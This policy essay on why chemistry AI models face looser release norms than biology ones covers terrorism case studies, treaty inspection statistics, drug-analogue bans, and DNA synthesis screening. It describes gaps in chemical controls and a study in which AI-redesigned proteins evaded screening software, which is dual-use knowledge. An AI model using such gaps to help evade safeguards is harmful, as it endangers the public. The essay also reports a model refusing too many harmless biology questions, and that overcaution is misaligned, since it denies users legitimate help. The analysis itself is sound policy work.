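The biological programme came first and failed completely. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek describes attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax from 1990 onwards, at targets including the Japanese parliament, an airport and two US naval bases. The cult produced an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid that was supposed to contain the toxin. Neither the liquid nor the anthrax is known to have harmed anyone, and cult members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well. The most likely reason is that the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium, although Bleek thinks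 it would probably have failed at a later step anyway.

Its chemists did better, making sarin and killing people with it more than once. EUISS says that the cult wanted as much as 80 metric tons but made only kilograms.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) bases its account of the cult's chemical and biological programmes on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, concluded that chemical weapons were the more accessible option for terrorists. He explained at the launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

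This is a single, strange case. The cult also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and Bleek attributes its biological failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the work. A more competent group might have succeeded. Still, the case undermines any ranking of weapons based only on their worst possible outcome. With the same people, money and intentions, the cult killed about 20 people with chemical weapons and none with biological weapons, even though biological weapons can kill more people.

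### Weighing likelihood against scale

The usual way to combine the two considerations is to calculate expected deaths, which are an event's probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious chemical attack would kill 1,000 people and a deliberate pandemic would kill 10 million. The chemical attack would have to be 10,000 times as likely as the pandemic to have the same expected deaths.

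Suppose that a chemical attack that would kill 1,000 people has a one in 20 chance of happening each year, and a pandemic that would kill 10 million has a one in 10,000 chance. The chemical attack is 500 times as likely, but the pandemic would kill 10,000 times as many people. The chemical attack therefore has 50 expected deaths a year and the pandemic has 1,000, or 20 times as many.

The result depends on guesses that nobody can check. If the chance of the pandemic is one in 200,000, the expected deaths are equal, and nobody can tell from the historical record whether the chance of something that has never happened is one in 10,000 or one in 200,000. The result also depends on the size of the chemical attack. To match the pandemic's expected deaths, an attack that killed 10,000 people would need to be 1,000 times as likely as the pandemic, while one that killed 13, as in Tokyo, would need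 to be about 770,000 times as likely.

People also disagree about which harms to count. Some, including some funders of biosecurity work, care mainly about human extinction. Suppose that one in every thousand deliberate pandemics would end humanity. The yearly risk of extinction would then be one in ten million, which is small but, for something so terrible, worth a lot of effort to reduce. A chemical attack of the size in the example would add nothing to that risk. Even a thousand such attacks a year would not end humanity, so greater frequency could not make up for their smaller scale.

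A city's emergency planner would look at the same numbers differently. Over ten years, the chance of at least one chemical attack is about 40%, and the chance of a deliberate pandemic is about 0.1%. The planner would reasonably spend most of the budget on chemical attacks because they are far more likely to happen during the planner's career.

A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard to a chemistry model needs to know whether it would prevent enough harm to justify the effort and disruption. The scale argument often leaves this question out. It shows that pandemics are worse, which settles only which risk should come first. In the example, a safeguard that stopped one chemical attack in ten would save five lives a year on average. That safeguard would be worth having if it took a few days' work, however bad pandemics are, but it might not be if it held up thousands of drug-discovery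 projects.

### Frequency, targeted poisoning and industrial releases

People who think that chemistry deserves more caution have three main replies to the scale argument.

Critics of this view point out that chemical weapons are in use now, while a deliberate pandemic is hypothetical. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, writes that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993 and affected many times more, often for years. He reprints a letter in which arms control experts cite almost 14,000 reported incidents in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Counting deaths from illegally made synthetic drugs would make the chemical death toll far larger, though governments mostly address those drugs by controlling materials.

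The frequency of chemical attacks is a better reason to take chemical weapons seriously than to restrict AI models, because armies using old, familiar chemicals carry out most of them. The United States and several European governments accuse Russia of using riot control agents and chloropicrin, an irritant from the First World War, in Ukraine. Using these chemicals doesn't require an AI model that generates molecules. The kind of chemical terrorism that an AI model might assist is much rarer. EUISS, writing in 2019, knew of no chemical terrorist attack on a similar scale since the one in Tokyo, and suggested that the difficulty of making the weapons, the risk of discovery and the small benefit to the attackers might explain why.

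Targeted poisoning is a different type of harm, which death tolls measure poorly. In 2017, assassins used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. The next year, somebody tried to kill the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. He and his daughter survived, but a woman who later came into contact with the poison's container died. EUISS notes that such operations need only a few grams.

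The small scale of a chemical weapon is an advantage for an assassin. Killing a few politicians, judges or journalists could do great damage to a country, and a pathogen that spread to strangers would be poorly suited to that. The usual reply is that the suspects in the best-known cases are states with their own chemical weapons expertise, which have little need for AI help. Aum Shinrikyo is an exception. EUISS reports that the group sprayed VX on four critics, killing one, and may have used it to execute around 20 of its own dissident members. Bleek, however, says that Aum's assassination attempts with agents such as VX always failed. A private group planning chemical assassinations today might get some help from an AI model, and a count of mass-casualty attacks would not include the harm.

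The third reply is that the scaling argument assumes an attacker has to make the chemical, when factories already make and store toxic chemicals in enormous quantities. The world produced more than 59 million metric tons of chlorine in 2012, according to EUISS. At Bhopal, a single release from one plant killed thousands of people without any weapon.

Attempts to exploit this have been much less deadly than Bhopal. In 2006 and 2007 al-Qaeda in Iraq blew up a series of lorries carrying liquid chlorine, but the explosions destroyed most of the gas, and what remained harmed few people. The attacks stopped once the Iraqi government halted the shipments. A tool that proposes new molecules would be of little use to someone who wants to release an existing one. Protecting chemical plants and transport matters far more in these cases, and the AI systems most relevant to such attacks are general-purpose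 models, which mostly have safeguards already.

None of the three replies shows that the worst chemical attack could be as deadly as the worst biological one. Targeted poisoning weakens the scale argument most, because a chemical tool could plausibly assist it and it is serious even when it kills few people.

### Do biology's norms really track contagion?

If developers of biology models are careful because pathogens spread, their precautions should concentrate on agents that spread. Anthrax and toxins are a useful test of this because anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person and toxins don't spread at all. A toxin is a poison that a living thing produces, such as ricin from castor beans. It can't multiply even inside its victim, so its harm depends on the amount released, as with a synthetic chemical. The Office of Technology Assessment considered toxins closer to chemical weapons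 than to biological ones in how attackers would deliver them and how they would affect people. Both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention cover toxins.

None of the six developers' thresholds for general-purpose models collected in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) mentions contagion or requires that a weapon be able to spread. Five name chemical threats alongside biological ones, and the sixth, Google DeepMind's, refers to help with causing "a mass casualty event". OpenAI's example for its highest level is a threat comparable to a new agent in the US health authorities' top category. That category includes smallpox and plague, which are contagious, but also anthrax and botulinum toxin.

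A decision in August 2026 is more telling because a developer had to choose which safeguards to keep. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been refusing too many harmless biology questions, so the company cut the number of blocks by about 85%. It kept them for dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A concern with contagion could explain the blocks on virology but not those on toxicology, since poisons don't spread.

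The reasons developers give publicly are closer to the scale argument. When Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, talked about somebody making "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", as quoted in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Pannu and colleagues' ranking of pandemics above toxins and the removal of certain viruses from Evo 2's training data also fit the scale argument.

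Safety testing has also given chemistry less attention than biology. In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, the section on chemical risks takes up less than a page, and the biological evaluations that follow are longer. More recent documents put the two fields under one heading but still treat them differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a single threshold for "chemical and biological" risk but describes the safeguards as biological. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the company's assessment, found that the newest automated test for the upper level of that threshold was a task in designing RNA sequences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again mentions safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but does not mention chemistry separately.

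Fear of a pandemic seems to have motivated the precautions, but they extend beyond pandemic threats. A defender of the scale argument could base the principle on mass casualties instead of contagion. It would then cover anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person but kills hundreds of thousands in the 1993 estimates, and still exclude most chemical attacks.

Toxins are harder to reconcile with this view. Developers may include them only because they already appear on official lists of dangerous biological agents, but in that case the norm follows a traditional boundary between subjects and has little to do with the amount of harm. A model that designs toxic proteins and one that designs toxic small molecules both yield products that can't reproduce and would have to be made and released in proportion to the number of victims. Yet the protein model's developers come under the protein-design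 pledge, if they have signed it, and can expect questions from biosecurity researchers, while the small-molecule model's developers can declare their work free of risk by ticking a box on a conference form.

### How far the scale argument holds

The difference in scale helps explain why the big AI companies began with biological weapons and why their tests still concentrate on them. It explains much less about chemistry's open norms, since there is little sign that chemists arrived at them by comparing chemical attacks with pandemics. A chemist who had judged the likely death toll too small to matter might be expected to say so. In the checklist answers, researchers wrote instead that the risk doesn't exist, or that the research belongs to another field. ether0's developers did consider risk, but they argued that the model added little to what people could already find out.

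The smaller scale of chemical attacks supports giving chemistry lower priority and less strict rules than biology, but not leaving it without any norm. A model that could help create a contagious pathogen deserves more testing and tighter access than almost any chemical tool, and it should come first if there is money for only one set of evaluations. Attacks that kill dozens or thousands are still worth some effort to prevent, though, and biology's norms already extend to toxins, whose harm is limited in the same way. The difference in scale also doesn't justify stricter norms for the many biological tools that have no connection with pandemics. How those tools compare with chemical ones depends on what each tool can do and what other obstacles its user would face in obtaining a weapon.

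## The view that chemistry is already controlled through materials

Someone who gets the name of a poisonous molecule from a model still has to buy the starting chemicals, find somewhere to work, avoid being poisoned and make enough to do harm. People who defend chemistry's open release norms often point out that governments already control these steps, and argue that they are better places to stop an attacker than the model.

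The strongest argument for this view is that chemists developed the main chemical weapons of the twentieth century long before AI, and much of the literature on them has been public for decades. Governments cannot make that literature secret again, so they have concentrated on what they can count, lock up and inspect: substances and the factories that make them. On this view, a norm against sharing chemistry models would slow down honest researchers to protect information that is mostly public already.

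Aum Shinrikyo's record supports this view. The cult had little trouble identifying which molecule to make, but even with its own production plant, it made only a tiny fraction of the sarin it wanted. It bought its chemicals through front companies before Japan had put the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) into national law, so defenders of this view can add that the same purchases would be harder today.

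### A ban based on purpose

The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose rather than by a list. Under Article II, a toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

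Chlorine shows why the drafters defined chemical weapons by purpose. The treaty allows a water company to store tons of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but prohibits an air force from loading a single cylinder onto a helicopter to drop on a town. The drafters could not sensibly ban chlorine itself, but a treaty that ignored it would have permitted the weapon used at Ypres.

The definition of a toxic chemical is just as broad. It covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. This includes molecules that nobody has thought of yet. The treaty does not cover AI models themselves, because they are not chemicals, munitions or devices for using them. But it also bans developing chemical weapons, and someone who used a model to do so could not defend themselves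 by saying they did the work on a computer.

### Schedules, declarations and inspections

Inspectors can't observe what a chemical is intended for, so the treaty also gives them three lists of chemicals to check, called schedules. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), which describes how the United Kingdom carries out the treaty, explains how the schedules differ. Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve and blister agents, have very few peaceful uses and are the most tightly controlled. Schedules 2 and 3 have looser rules, and industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Operators must also declare plants that make other organic chemicals, generally once they produce more than 200 tonnes a year.

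Each year, companies and universities tell a national authority what they made, used or traded. The authority passes this to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year, and sends a forecast for scheduled chemicals before the next year begins. The OPCW then selects sites, and its inspectors visit them to check whether the activity matches the paperwork.

The OPCW carried out 200 of these routine industry inspections in 2024 (OPCW, 2025), compared with 241 per year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The last column below shows the average wait between visits to a site if the 2024 pace continued, which is the number of sites divided by the number of inspections.

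| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average years between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

Inspectors sensibly focus on the sites with the most dangerous chemicals. Their 200 inspections in 2024 raised no serious doubts about compliance, though 11 raised issues that needed more attention. Only six of the 200 involved taking and analysing samples.

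When one country exports a scheduled chemical to another, both should report the shipment. The two reports disagreed for 567 (70%) of the 807 transfers large enough to need declaring. Most of these mismatches are probably clerical, since countries count shipments in different ways and at different times, but having so many would make a suspicious one hard to notice.

The treaty allows any member state that suspects cheating to request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters majority. As of the end of 2024, no state had ever requested one. The OPCW's staff, the Secretariat, cannot open an investigation on its own initiative, as the director-general told member states in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

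### National laws and trade controls

The CWC binds governments, so its effect on a private person depends on national law. In Britain, anyone who wants to make, possess or use a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence, with a few exemptions, mostly for medicine and safety. Eleven organisations received individual licences in 2025, and two of them could produce the chemicals. The national authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, and the OPCW made five inspections there. These controls are a serious barrier to someone trying to obtain a listed agent.

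Several other systems cover ingredients and equipment.

- *Export controls.* The Australia Group is an informal club of more than 40 governments, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Members agree on lists of precursors, production equipment and biological agents, and each requires its own exporters to get a licence. The lists are not legally binding.
- *Explosives precursors.* Since 2021, European Union rules have stopped shops from selling certain chemicals to the general public above set concentrations, except to licence holders where a country issues licences. Sellers must report suspicious purchases and significant thefts within 24 hours. The aim is to prevent bombings, but the rules also train sellers to notice odd customers.
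- *Drug precursors.* A 1988 United Nations convention lists chemicals that traffickers use to make illegal drugs. Exporting countries can warn importing countries about a shipment before it leaves, so that officials can check whether the buyer is real.

These controls restrict some information as well as materials. The Australia Group's lists also cover technology and software connected with the controlled items, but the group exempts basic research and anything in the public domain. A company could therefore need a licence to send a restricted file privately to a foreign customer, while a researcher who posted an equivalent file publicly probably wouldn't. For AI models, this oddly favours open release over private sale.

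### Why biology might lean on information instead

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also bans weapons by purpose, in wording much like the CWC's, but it has no inspectors, no compulsory declarations from industry and no equivalent of the OPCW, only a support unit of a few people. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

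Biological materials are also harder to track than chemical ones. An inspector at a chemical plant can compare the tonnes that went in with the tonnes that came out. A microbiologist can grow a large culture from a tiny sample, and many dangerous microbes occur in nature, so a count of what a laboratory holds now reveals little about what it could hold a few days later. Some countries license laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens, but nobody can verify stocks of bacteria the way the OPCW verifies declared stocks of nerve agent.

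Once dangerous knowledge is public, biologists who worry about misuse have fewer ways to intervene than chemists, who have OPCW inspectors in The Hague and licences at the border. Biologists therefore have good reason to pay more attention to the knowledge itself. This is a plausible account of how the two fields' cultures diverged.

Controls on materials don't fully explain why chemistry has weaker AI release norms than biology. The protein-design pledge relies heavily on buying DNA only from companies that screen their orders, which is also a control on materials. Biologists seem to want controls on both materials and AI releases. Toxins don't fit the explanation either, since two of them are on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention and developers still treat toxin design as biology.

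### What Syria showed about declarations

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, a few weeks after the sarin attack on Ghouta, and by the following year the OPCW had verified that its declared stockpile was destroyed. Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR 2026) counts 222 chemical attacks over the whole war, some of them before Syria joined the CWC, and blames the Islamic State for five.

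Many of the later attacks used chlorine, which countries can legally own and no schedule lists. *Syria* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), summarises the latest OPCW finding, that a Syrian military helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016 and injured 35 named people. The finding came more than nine years after the attack.

Inspectors did notice that Syria's declaration was wrong. They raised 26 issues with it from 2014 onwards, and Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six warfare agents. According to the OPCW (2026), 19 of the issues were still open in February 2026 and involved large quantities of agents and munitions.

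The munitions were found only after Assad's government fell. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to the UN record of a Security Council meeting. Newsday reports that Syria originally declared 26 locations and that the OPCW has reason to believe there are 100 more. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today, in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, that he doubts anyone will ever produce a fully accurate declaration.

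The OPCW could tell that Syria's hostile government was hiding something, but it couldn't make the government hand it over. That is still more than the BWC could have done. The lesson for AI policy is limited because Syria had its own weapons scientists and didn't need a chemistry model.

The Islamic State more closely resembles the people AI developers worry about. OPCW investigators concluded that it fired sulfur mustard at the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015. A field hospital treated 55 casualties, at least 11 of whom had symptoms consistent with sulfur mustard. The group held territory where no national authority was issuing licences or checking suppliers. Controls on materials depend on a working government where someone makes the weapon, whereas anyone can download an open model from anywhere.

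The treaty's inspectors were also never meant to find small groups. The requirement to declare a site covers plants that make hundreds of tonnes a year, but not a rented garage. The OPCW argues that fully implementing the treaty helps counter terrorism because it leads to national licences and police powers. But stopping a small group depends on those national systems and on suppliers noticing a strange order.

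### Controls that lapse or run out of money

The United States used to control dangerous chemicals through a programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007. Sites holding any of about 300 such chemicals had to report them to the government. Officials ranked the sites by risk, and about 3,200 high-risk ones had to keep an approved security plan, accept inspections and let the government check staff against its terrorism watchlist.

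Congress let the legal authority for CFATS, the US program designed to stop terrorists from stealing chemicals, expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted almost unanimously to extend it, but a single senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Two years later Congress had still not revived it. The responsible agency offers voluntary advice and visits, but it can't require a security plan or check names against the watchlist. Safety and environmental rules, drug-precursor rules and the CWC still apply to the sites it covered.

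The OPCW is short of money too. Koblentz describes a halt in US funding during 2026, and in a letter reprinted by Erath he puts the unpaid sum at $17 million, about a fifth of the organisation's annual budget. The OPCW's financial advisers warned in the summer that it might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the gap had grown to a quarter of the €83 million budget by late November. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff operations would pause in December, and work to destroy the weapons found in Syria may have to stop.

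Chemicals would still be controlled during a few months without inspections, because licensing and customs checks don't depend on funding from The Hague. But anyone who defends open models on the ground that chemicals are already monitored should check periodically that the monitoring continues. Nobody has proposed tightening chemistry's release norms while the inspections are on hold, and no one seems likely to.

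### Why lists lag behind new molecules

Most of these systems rely on lists of named chemicals, which customs officers, suppliers and inspectors use to know what to look for. But a regulator can add a molecule only after somebody has noticed it, identified it and agreed that it is dangerous, while a chemist can often change a known molecule slightly and get an unlisted one with a similar effect.

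Synthetic opioids are the best-documented example. According to US death certificates, deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone (mostly fentanyl and related drugs) rose from about 3,100 in 2013 to about 28,500 in 2017 and nearly 74,000 in 2022, then fell to about 48,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure is more than half the number of people killed by gas in the First World War.

For years governments banned fentanyl analogues one at a time. A laboratory would identify a new analogue in a seized packet or a dead user, officials would assemble the evidence, and a ban would take effect months later. By then, sellers had often switched to another analogue. In February 2018 the United States temporarily banned the whole class of fentanyl-related substances, defining it by shared chemical structure instead of naming each drug. China also banned the whole class in May 2019, and Congress made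 the American ban permanent in July 2025.

The class-wide bans worked in that far fewer new versions of fentanyl appeared afterwards, but the trade adapted. Traffickers shifted towards buying precursors and making fentanyl themselves. The United Nations has been adding those precursors to its lists, with two in 2017, three in 2022 and two in 2024. Some sellers switched to nitazenes, an unrelated family of opioids that the fentanyl bans didn't cover. Britain and China both introduced class-wide bans on nitazenes in 2025.

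Most of the people in these figures died from ordinary fentanyl, which governments had controlled for decades, so the death toll doesn't measure how badly lists lag. They died because a listed drug still got into the country, and a better list wouldn't have helped. This weakens the argument about materials more than the lag does, because controls on substances failed badly even with large police budgets and a well-known target.

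Controls should work better against chemical weapons than against drugs, because drug dealers have millions of paying customers and can afford to lose shipments, while a chemical attacker has no market to fund repeated attempts. But regulators learn about new drugs from constant seizures and overdoses. They have no such stream of evidence for weapons, and may not learn of a new agent until it has harmed someone.

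A class-wide ban broad enough to cover the next dangerous molecule also covers harmless ones and possible medicines, which researchers then need permission to study. Drug regulators could accept this because one family of drugs was killing tens of thousands of people a year. Banning every class of molecule that might contain a poison would be much harder to justify.

### Novichok and the reply from purpose

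The CWC's lists had the same problem. Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and a Russian chemist described the programme publicly in the 1990s. The agents were still missing from the Schedules when somebody used one against Sergei Skripal in March 2018. Member states agreed to add them in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. These were the first additions to the Schedules since the treaty began. Like the drug regulators, the member states listed whole families as well as single substances.

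Specialists had known about the agents for over twenty years, so novelty didn't cause this delay. Governments had avoided discussing them, partly because publicly listing an agent reveals that it exists and roughly what it is. That silence was a control on information, which shows that states haven't relied only on controlling materials in chemistry.

Two months after the additions took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. Laboratories working for the OPCW found that he had been poisoned with a nerve agent that was similar to the newly listed ones but not on the Schedules.

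Defenders of the treaty can fairly reply that the general purpose criterion covered both poisonings from the beginning, since using any toxic chemical to kill a person is outside the permitted purposes. The Schedules only determine which chemicals need routine declarations. A newly invented molecule is still covered by the ban, and in that respect the CWC is better designed than drug laws that depend on named substances.

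The answer is correct about the law, but a prohibition doesn't help anyone detect a violation. A supplier filling an order for an unlisted chemical can't tell what the buyer intends, and customs software searches for names. After an attack, the ban lets prosecutors bring charges and governments impose sanctions, which may deter people who expect to be caught. The ban did not produce quick results against a powerful state. The Trench's *OPCW*, a record of the organisation's 2021 conference, mentions a joint statement by 55 member states about Navalny's poisoning, and none of them later requested a challenge inspection in Russia.

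The OPCW's advisers on AI note that AI tools could help the organisation anticipate new chemicals of concern that the Schedules may not cover, but that somebody could misuse the same tools to design toxic chemicals with less time and expertise. They add that automated laboratories could change the usual signs of weapons work, which matters for anyone hoping to intervene at the laboratory stage.

### Do developers rely on the treaty?

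In the checklist answers from chemistry papers, no developer argues that inspectors and export licences make releasing the model safe. If the CWC had caused chemistry's open norms, some developers would presumably have mentioned it when explaining why they released a model.

ether0 is the one case where the treaty clearly entered into a developer's thinking, and it worked in the opposite direction, since FutureHouse used the Schedules to decide what the model should refuse. FutureHouse's point that the model gives little help with practical work comes closer to the materials view, but it would be equally true without a treaty.

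The treaty could still have had an indirect effect. Chemists may have a general sense that chemical weapons are a solved problem and that an agency is in charge of them, especially since the OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013 and finished verifying the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023. People seldom write about risks they never thought to worry about, so the lack of discussion in their papers can't rule this out. It does suggest that few developers deliberately chose to rely on controls over materials.

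The treaty could justify chemistry's weaker norms even if it did not cause them. As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year would try to make a chemical weapon, and controls on materials stop 90 of them. If a safeguard on AI models deterred a fifth of the 100, including a fifth of the 10 whom the controls miss, it would prevent two successful attempts. Without the controls, it would prevent 20. The controls make the safeguard a tenth as valuable, which is a real reason for chemistry to have lighter norms than a field without such controls, but two attempts are still worth preventing if the safeguard imposes little burden.

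The calculation assumes that AI leaves the controls as strong as before. If models helped people find substances or methods that the lists don't cover, so that the controls stopped 80 of 100 attempts instead of 90, the number of successes would double to 20 with no more people trying. Nobody has published a good estimate of how likely this is. Because of this possibility, the materials argument is strongest for a model that answers questions about well-known agents, whose ingredients governments already watch, and weakest for a model built to propose unlisted molecules.

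## The view that chemistry has no counterpart to DNA synthesis screening

Before making DNA to order, a company can use software to measure how closely the customer's sequence resembles something dangerous. This is called DNA synthesis screening, and chemistry has nothing quite like it. A chemical supplier has a harder job because it can't look up a molecule that isn't on any list.

If chemistry has no counterpart to DNA synthesis screening, people could use that to argue either against or for limits on chemistry models. They could argue that rules for AI models work by supporting a physical check, so rules for chemistry models would have nothing to support. They could also argue that a field without a physical check has a greater need for limits on its models. Hardly anyone has argued either position for chemistry in print, so most of the evidence has to come from biology.

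### What happens to a DNA order

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence of letters to a company and get the DNA in the post. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the checks that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, agreed on in 2009.

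Software compares the ordered DNA with a database of regulated pathogens and with public libraries of known sequences. It also works out which protein the DNA would code for and compares that protein too. If the order matches a sequence of concern (DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin), a human expert reviews the order and accepts it, asks for more checks on the customer, or rejects it.

The company also checks the buyer. Customers give their institution and address, and the company compares their names with government lists. Anyone who wants DNA from a regulated pathogen has to explain what it is for. Suppose a university vaccine group orders part of a gene from a dangerous virus. The software flags the order, the reviewer confirms that the group exists and does this kind of work, and the company ships the DNA. The company should refuse the same order from someone with a home address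 and no institution.

Human review is the expensive part of screening. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing it with an automatic comparison against a prepared list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Others in the field criticised the plan, and the two companies dropped it within months.

### From industry habit to funding rule

Companies started screening before any government asked them to. In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had used commercially bought DNA and the published sequence of poliovirus to build a working copy of the virus. One early manufacturer, Blue Heron, was already checking orders, and it agreed to test new screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London.

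The companies acted partly out of public spirit, but Epstein and colleagues say they also wanted to head off badly designed laws. A 2004 US law had made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus punishable by at least 25 years in prison, and its wording was broad enough for manufacturers to worry about filling an innocent-looking order. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2015 review found that most companies followed it.

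The government then went further because of AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a screening framework. The White House science office (OSTP) announced it in *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which presents it as a way to manage the risks of AI. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due in April 2025 and covered sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. The minimum length was to drop to 50 in October 2026.

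In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers and report flagged orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, and requires new ones to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

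The DNA synthesis screening requirement does not cover privately funded laboratories, and about a quarter of US research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. Senator Cotton's office says several DNA companies endorse one of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, according to NTI.

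*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, October 2026) reports that Britain and the European Union had no binding requirement either. The British government issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. China has no national policy, although some of its largest manufacturers have joined the industry consortium.

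The legal difference between biology and chemistry is therefore smaller than people sometimes suppose. Most big DNA synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily, and one government is gradually making screening compulsory for orders from researchers it funds. Chemistry's legal controls are older and in many ways stricter, but they don't let anyone routinely check what a customer plans to make.

### A concrete test for biology models

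Because DNA synthesis screening exists, people who worry about biological AI can ask specifically whether a DNA company's software would catch a dangerous sequence designed by a model. A developer can test this and quantify the result.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) gives the ability to evade screening as an example of something developers can't be expected to measure in their ordinary performance tests. Protein designers have good reason to test whether a protein folds properly, but no commercial reason to test whether screening would flag an order for it, so somebody has to ask for that test.

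Companies that screen DNA orders could also use information from design software. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggests that a design tool could attach a tamper-proof record of how the user arrived at a sequence. A DNA company that received this record with an order would know more about the customer's intentions than it could learn from the sequence alone. A chemistry tool could produce such a record too, but it isn't obvious who would read it.

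### The Microsoft study and its restricted data

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reports the best-known test of this sort. A team from Microsoft and partner organisations checked whether screening software would recognise proteins of concern after AI tools had redesigned them. The software missed thousands of the redesigned versions. The team then worked with the software's makers to develop and deploy updates that caught far more of them.

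The study tested the software and didn't establish that the redesigned proteins would work. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools of the time might not be able to produce a protein that both worked and escaped the repaired software. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026) that the repaired software was holding up against widely used design tools. They still expect this type of screening to become less effective as the tools improve, and nobody has a replacement ready to deploy.

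How the team published matters at least as much for release norms as what it found. Releasing everything could have helped someone get an order past companies that hadn't yet installed the fix, but other researchers needed some of the material to check the work or build on it.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise. The paper is public, but the team sorted the data and code behind it into tiers by how much harm they could do, beginning with low-risk summaries. Researchers who want the restricted material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether to grant access. The 2026 follow-up used the same arrangement.

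This is managed access applied to a paper's supporting files, and it shows that a release norm can allow options between publication and secrecy. Screening made it easier to sort the files by risk, because the researchers knew which defence an attacker would try to get past. They could therefore tell that a file showing which designs had passed was more dangerous than a summary of how many had.

A chemist with a file of computer-generated molecules has no equally clear way to sort it. They could check the molecules against the Schedules, but an unlisted molecule isn't necessarily safe. Even so, they could require people to apply for access to the whole file.

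### Did screening produce biology's AI norms?

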